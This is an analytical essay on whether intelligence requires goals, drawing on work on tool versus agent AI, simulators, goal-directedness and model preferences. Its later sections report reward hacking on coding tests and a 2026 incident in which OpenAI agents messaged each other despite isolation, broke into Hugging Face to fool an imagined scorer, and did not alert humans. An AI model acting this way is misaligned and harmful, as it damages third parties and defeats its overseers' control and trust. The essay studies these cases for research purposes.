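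Human patients provide some evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who lost nearly all initiative after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. They might sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds were blank. When prompted, they could hold a conversation or solve problems, and some scored normally on intelligence tests. Most people would call such a patient intelligent but severely disabled.

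These patients show that people can keep their ability to solve problems even after losing most of their initiative. They don't show that someone could *become* intelligent without goals, because they had spent decades pursuing goals before they fell ill.

### Pursuing, keeping and originating a goal

Both sides talk about "goals" or "autonomy" as if a system either had them or didn't. At least three different requirements are involved:

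1. **Pursuing a given goal.** The user asks for a van on the 30th, and the system chooses steps that lead to one.
2. **Keeping the goal over time.** Two weeks later the firm cancels, and the system still acts to get her furniture to Bristol.
3. **Originating a goal.** The system decides, without anyone having asked, that she should move to Bristol.

General competence is hard to imagine without some ability to pursue a given goal. Even an oracle has to select an answer that fits the question, and a hard question may require it to choose a method, check the result and try again. If Chen and colleagues' oracle can do this, it pursues the goal of answering correctly while it works on the question, but it has no goal that continues after it answers.

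Keeping a goal over time matters more for some definitions of general intelligence than for others. A person who forgot every request after an hour could still solve difficult problems within the hour, but couldn't organise a house move alone. If a definition includes doing long tasks independently, a system needs to keep each goal for at least as long as the task lasts. It may be able to do this with saved notes, much as people use calendars.

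Few definitions require a system to originate its goals. Legg and Hutter's and McCarthy's don't. The requirement is also hard to state, because people don't choose all of their own goals either. For example, nobody decides to dislike hunger. But people form new goals from the ones they didn't choose, and a system can do something similar on a small scale, as SHRDLU did when it moved the green block out of the way. A definition that required more than subgoals of this kind would have to specify how far a goal must be from anything the system was given to count as the system's own.

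If language models turned out to have no persistent goals, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would be right that the models fall short of human autonomy, but it wouldn't follow that the models lack general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

### Tools and agents

People who design AI systems have argued about the related question of whether a very capable system could remain a tool. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that it couldn't. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

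Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought it was a mistake to describe a tool as wanting anything, since it has no instruction to bring the result about.

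He also objected to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's definition of an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to accomplish them. Under this definition, every AI is an agent, but that doesn't show which machines are possible. The same objection applies to Sutton's first step. Someone who prefers another definition can accept everything Sutton says about text prediction and still call the predictor intelligent.

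Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to gather and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software already searches for good answers in tool mode. Yudkowsky's point is plausible if "goals" means whatever directs the search for an answer, but a program can direct its search for a route without trying to get anyone to drive along it.

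A separate worry is that the best plan may involve letting the AI act for the user. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the AI itself is an unusually effective resource for the person using it. Asked for the cheapest reliable way to move house, a very capable tool might recommend that the user let it negotiate with the removal firms. This may just be good advice rather than an attempt to gain control, but a user who follows it has turned the tool into an agent.

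In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern thinks that users will keep turning tools into agents because agents perform better, partly because they are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process while the person stays involved. A tool might find a replacement van in a second, but the van may be gone by the time the user reads the message. The companies that began selling agents in 2025 also seem to have concluded that customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that laboratories are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense.

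Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect often learns more from the same number of observations, just as a doctor learns more by ordering the right test than by reading a fixed list of results. He adds that the best agent should at least match the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. This assumes the agent can learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

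But Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. An oracle could do both without acting in the outside world. His argument is good evidence that a capable system needs to control its own thinking, and that access to the world is often useful. It doesn't show that general intelligence requires access to the world or lasting goals.

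### A scientist that doesn't act

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to stay non-agentic. One of its two main parts would produce theories that explain observations and estimate how probable each theory is. The other would use those theories to answer questions. The researchers wanted to train the system to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people.

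For instance, the user might ask whether her furniture will need a second trip. Suppose the system gives an 80% probability to the theory that her measurements are right. The chance of a second trip is 10% if they are right and 90% if they are wrong, so its answer would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. A system rewarded for satisfied customers might learn to give a lower, more comforting number, but this one should have no incentive to do so.

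Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The proposal assumes that understanding the world doesn't require trying to change it. This is compatible with Gwern's observation that experiments help people learn, because the system could suggest an experiment and let someone else decide whether to run it, though it might learn more slowly that way. The design separates intelligence from agency within the system, but users could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having another program carry out the answer.

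### Ability and the content of goals

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A final goal is something that a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis is easy to confuse with the separate claim that intelligence doesn't require goals.

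Two equally good planners could know the same facts about vans, leases and traffic, while one worked to get the user to Bristol and the other to keep her in Leeds. Making the second planner more intelligent would help it find better ways to keep her there, but wouldn't by itself give it a reason to stop. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that a developer is equally likely to produce either planner.

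Bostrom's thesis also leaves open whether a planner could have no final goal at all. Someone could accept it and agree with Sutton that every intelligent system must have some goal. Karnofsky's tool could satisfy the thesis too, since the same route-finding program can calculate a route to Bristol or Leeds, depending on the destination the user types.

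## Do systems trained on language acquire goals?

People usually write because they want something, so a network that learns to predict text has to take their goals into account. It can do this without sharing them, just as a landlord can guess what a tenant's letter will ask for without wanting the same thing.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting the next word can involve inferring what the writer believes and wants. Suppose a letter to a landlord begins by saying that the writer has paid on time for six years. She may want a lower rent or a reference for a new flat, and the network gives these aims probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the next sentence mentions "rent" in half the letters asking for a lower rent and a tenth of those asking for a reference, the word has a 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38% chance of appearing. If the letter then mentions a new job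 in Bristol, the probability that she wants a reference might rise to 90%, and the chance of "rent" would fall to 14%.

The network is trained only on the letters, with no record of what the tenants were thinking. Andreas nevertheless concludes from a survey of experiments that even the error-prone models of 2022 could infer a writer's goals and use them in what they wrote next. But the goal in this example is the tenant's, and the same network could just as easily write the landlord's refusal.

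### One network, many characters

In September 2022 a writer known as janus developed a general account of language models along these lines. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that earlier researchers had imagined agents that pursue a goal by themselves, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next one, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT was instead a simulator, which could produce characters who behaved like any of these.

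Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Anna was determined to move to Bristol on Friday. Her brother Tom was just as determined to keep her in Leeds." The model might have Anna book a van, Tom cancel it and Anna borrow one from a friend. Anna's actions steer towards Bristol and Tom's towards Leeds, but the same network produces both. If the user adds that Tom changes his mind, the model stops having him obstruct Anna and continues the story. The network itself isn't steering towards either city. Janus compared such a network to the laws of physics, which apply equally to people with opposed aims and to rocks.

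As Sutton argued, predicting text doesn't influence that text, so pretraining doesn't directly train a network to steer a conversation, though the network might still learn to. Janus concluded instead that the characters a network simulates could be capable agents even though the network wasn't one.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in similar terms. A hidden prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script as that character would. The paper compares the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

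They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, the model might name a kettle. If she then regenerates the reply, it might name a toaster, which fits the answers equally well, because it never chose an object. Shanahan and colleagues add that this is easy to fix, for example by letting the model record an object in a hidden note.

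A similar check could help show whether a chatbot has a goal. If it seems to be trying to keep a user in Leeds, she could generate its last reply fifty times. If nearly all the versions argue for staying, something stable is causing this, though it might only be an instruction in the hidden prompt. If half of them help her prepare to leave, the first reply came from only one of the characters the chatbot could have played in that conversation.

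According to Shanahan and colleagues, the underlying simulator has no goals, "not even simulated versions". In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them or claimed to be in love with them. On the role-play account, the model was playing familiar parts, such as the rejected lover, with no true self behind them. But Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when the role-play has real effects. For example, if a model playing a character called Tom really cancels Anna's moving van, she can't move on Friday.

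### What post-training may add

The role-play paper is mainly about base models. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. A base model might continue a question about vans as an advertisement or a quarrel, but after this training the model responds as the assistant to most prompts. The assistant's aim of helping then comes closer to being a goal of the system because it persists in more circumstances, though users can often get the model to play another character.

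Training on checkable results also pushes a system towards whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Facebook's negotiating program bargained hard only after its developers rewarded it for scoring points. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported a more worrying case, in which a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without doing the work, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. The model may have learned how to do this from text, but the reward made it do so regularly.

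On one account, a model learns from text what it looks like to pursue many kinds of goals, and post-training largely determines which ones it pursues by default.

### Does the assistant want anything?

Some philosophers think that a reliable pattern of behaviour is enough for desire. According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT. An argument of this kind goes roughly as follows:

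1. If attributing a desire to a system explains its behaviour well, the system has that desire.
2. We can explain much of what an assistant does by supposing that it wants to help. If a user says she can't get the keys until noon, we expect it to suggest an afternoon van, even though we know nothing about its weights.
3. Therefore, the assistant wants to help.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person wrote such replies, we would assume that she wanted to be cooperative. He asks whether the same is true of language models and, if so, exactly which desires they have. This is hard to tell from ordinary conversations, because a system that wants to help, one that wants a good rating and one that wants to continue the script convincingly would all suggest the afternoon van. Their replies might differ if the user had fallen in love with a house she couldn't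 afford, because the helpful answer would be unwelcome.

Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that even very simple creatures could have desires. This makes it easier to accept that an assistant has desires, but it also makes the claim less informative, since it wouldn't follow that the assistant feels anything or has plans beyond the current conversation.

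On the other side, Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* argues that ChatGPT lacks emotions and humanlike beliefs and desires. An interpretationist could agree and still attribute desires to it, since a desire might not have to be like a human one. The role-play account is a bigger challenge, because if one sentence can turn the assistant into a clerk who hates customers, the desire to help seems to belong to the character and not to the model. The interpretationist can reply that the model plays the clerk out of a desire to help, as a helpful actor plays a villain when the director asks. That reply works for a part the user requested, but less well for Bing's threats, which nobody wanted.

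*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines internal representations separately from dispositions to act, and argues that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But representing a goal isn't enough to have one. In the example of the letter to the landlord, the network can represent the tenant's goal without being disposed to get her a lower rent.

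### Do models use the abilities they have?

One way to study these dispositions is to give a model a goal and see how fully it pursues it. A low score on a task could mean that the model can't do better or that it isn't using its full ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this formula:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

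R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the researchers would expect if the model fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model was given three, four or five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block would cut the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors there to simulate which blocks it would choose for the tower if it measured as carefully as it could.

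Two blocks chosen at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm, while the tallest two have an average total height of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.78. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measurement errors allow.

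Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the updates contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, though most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to making full use of their abilities that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

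The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they measure a general tendency. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of effort, because combining several steps may take an ability that the separate tests miss. The results are from early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which often invented the simulator's replies. Because the researchers supplied the goal every time, the test can't show whether a model has goals of its own. In a 2023 study that Everitt and colleagues cite, Hong and colleagues found that language models in conversation didn't try to achieve anything by themselves or plan for how the conversation would turn out, which fits the simulator account.

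### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values that nobody had assigned to language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

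Next, they tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of utility, which measures how strongly a model favours an outcome. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for the parrot and 0.2 for a cat, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time, because Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79.

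The researchers also looked for cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and reported that some models valued AIs above people. They also changed these preferences by training a model to match the views of a citizens' assembly.

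The results rule out random answers, but they don't show that a model acts on its preferences. A model that predicts how a consistent character would answer will also give consistent answers. It could also rank towns by population consistently without wanting any of them to grow. Mazeika and colleagues say they mainly measured stated preferences, which come from asking, rather than revealed preferences, which come from watching what someone does. A model might rank property rights for AIs highly in this test but never promote them while doing a task such as booking vans.

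Stated preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined survey-based tests of language models' cultural values and found that the answers shifted with the wording and format of the question. They also questioned whether a model's views on a few issues predict its views on others, and whether prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture.

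Both findings can be true. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it is option A and 55% of the time when it is option B. Mazeika and colleagues would average these and record a preference of 75%. That average may be very consistent with the model's other averages, even though any single answer depends heavily on the order. The format also has no "neither" option, so a model with almost no preference still has to choose. A deployed agent encounters a decision in only one form, so its average over many forms may be a poor guide to what it will do.

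### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a secret string from a target program, and was told that any other approach would fail. But the benchmark's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

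Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the strings. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the imagined scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

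METR had another AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
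| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for data access because it considered this social engineering. But ethical concerns rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

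### Why did the agents do it?

Most of these agents had a goal, at least in the weak sense of the word. They kept working towards a passing score as one approach after another failed, much as SHRDLU found another way to pick up a block. It is harder to say where that goal came from and whether they had others.

The agents are better described as pursuing a pass at the expense of the instructions than as pursuing the task too literally. Being too literal would fit their interest in the scorer, but the literal instructions ruled out what they did. Neither description explains why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. For example, an agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer.

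That agent sacrificed less than it might seem, because it had already judged its own chances of passing to be near zero. Other agents put their own task first. One set up an experiment to send the others information about the scorer, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it might have spoiled the result. Still, an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to help others once it could no longer pass.

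Another explanation is that training rewarded this kind of behaviour. If agents sometimes passed training tasks by exploiting the checker, reinforcement learning would have taught them to look for ways to do so. Training might also explain the cooperation, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases. According to OpenAI, agents had also used unauthorised message boards during training since May. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because METR's investigation didn't cover training's role in the behaviour.

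The agents might also have had a goal of their own, such as making the whole group more powerful. Some wrote about helping "the collective", and two-thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or login details in general. But most of this activity also served the plan to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, which we might expect agents with secret plans to do.

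According to the role-play account, the agents may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Science fiction contains many stories about machines that discover one another and join forces, and one agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" This could help explain the style of the messages, but the attack was real whether or not the agents were playing a role.

All this depends heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not show what caused their actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, because many were millions of tokens long. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that its summaries could be too charitable to the agents.

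### What would tell the explanations apart?

A disposition learned from reward can itself be a goal, so these explanations overlap. They still predict different behaviour if researchers change the agents' situation:

| Change | If the agent is pursuing its given task | If it has learned to seek passing scores | If it wants to make other agents more powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable in the intended way | It solves the task and stops | It may still look for a way to fool the scorer | It keeps helping the others afterwards |
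| The instructions accept an honest report that the task is impossible | It reports this and stops | It may keep looking for another way to pass | It reports this but stays on the message board |
| The task is unrelated and has no score | It does the task | It may look for a hidden check | It looks for other agents and more access |
| Developers retrain it without the suspected rewards | It behaves much as before | It mostly stops | This depends on where the goal came from |

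No single result would settle whether systems trained on language acquire goals. An agent might, for instance, stay on the message board because another agent had given it an assignment. If many agents with different instructions stayed, though nobody had asked them to and staying interfered with their own tasks, that would be much better evidence that they had a goal of their own.

Retraining is the most informative way to test whether rewards caused a behaviour, but normally only the developer can do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances. METR couldn't run experiments on the internal model because OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access to it after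 the incident.

To test whether learning language produces goals, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model saved after each stage of training. A pure base model would be hard to use as an agent, so they could start with a copy that had only light instruction tuning. They could give this copy and the finished model the same impossible tasks, tools and message board. If the early copy also tried to fool the scorer, reinforcement learning couldn't be necessary for the behaviour. If the early copy tried just as hard to solve the tasks but reported that they were impossible, while the finished model tried to fool the scorer, later training would be the likely cause.
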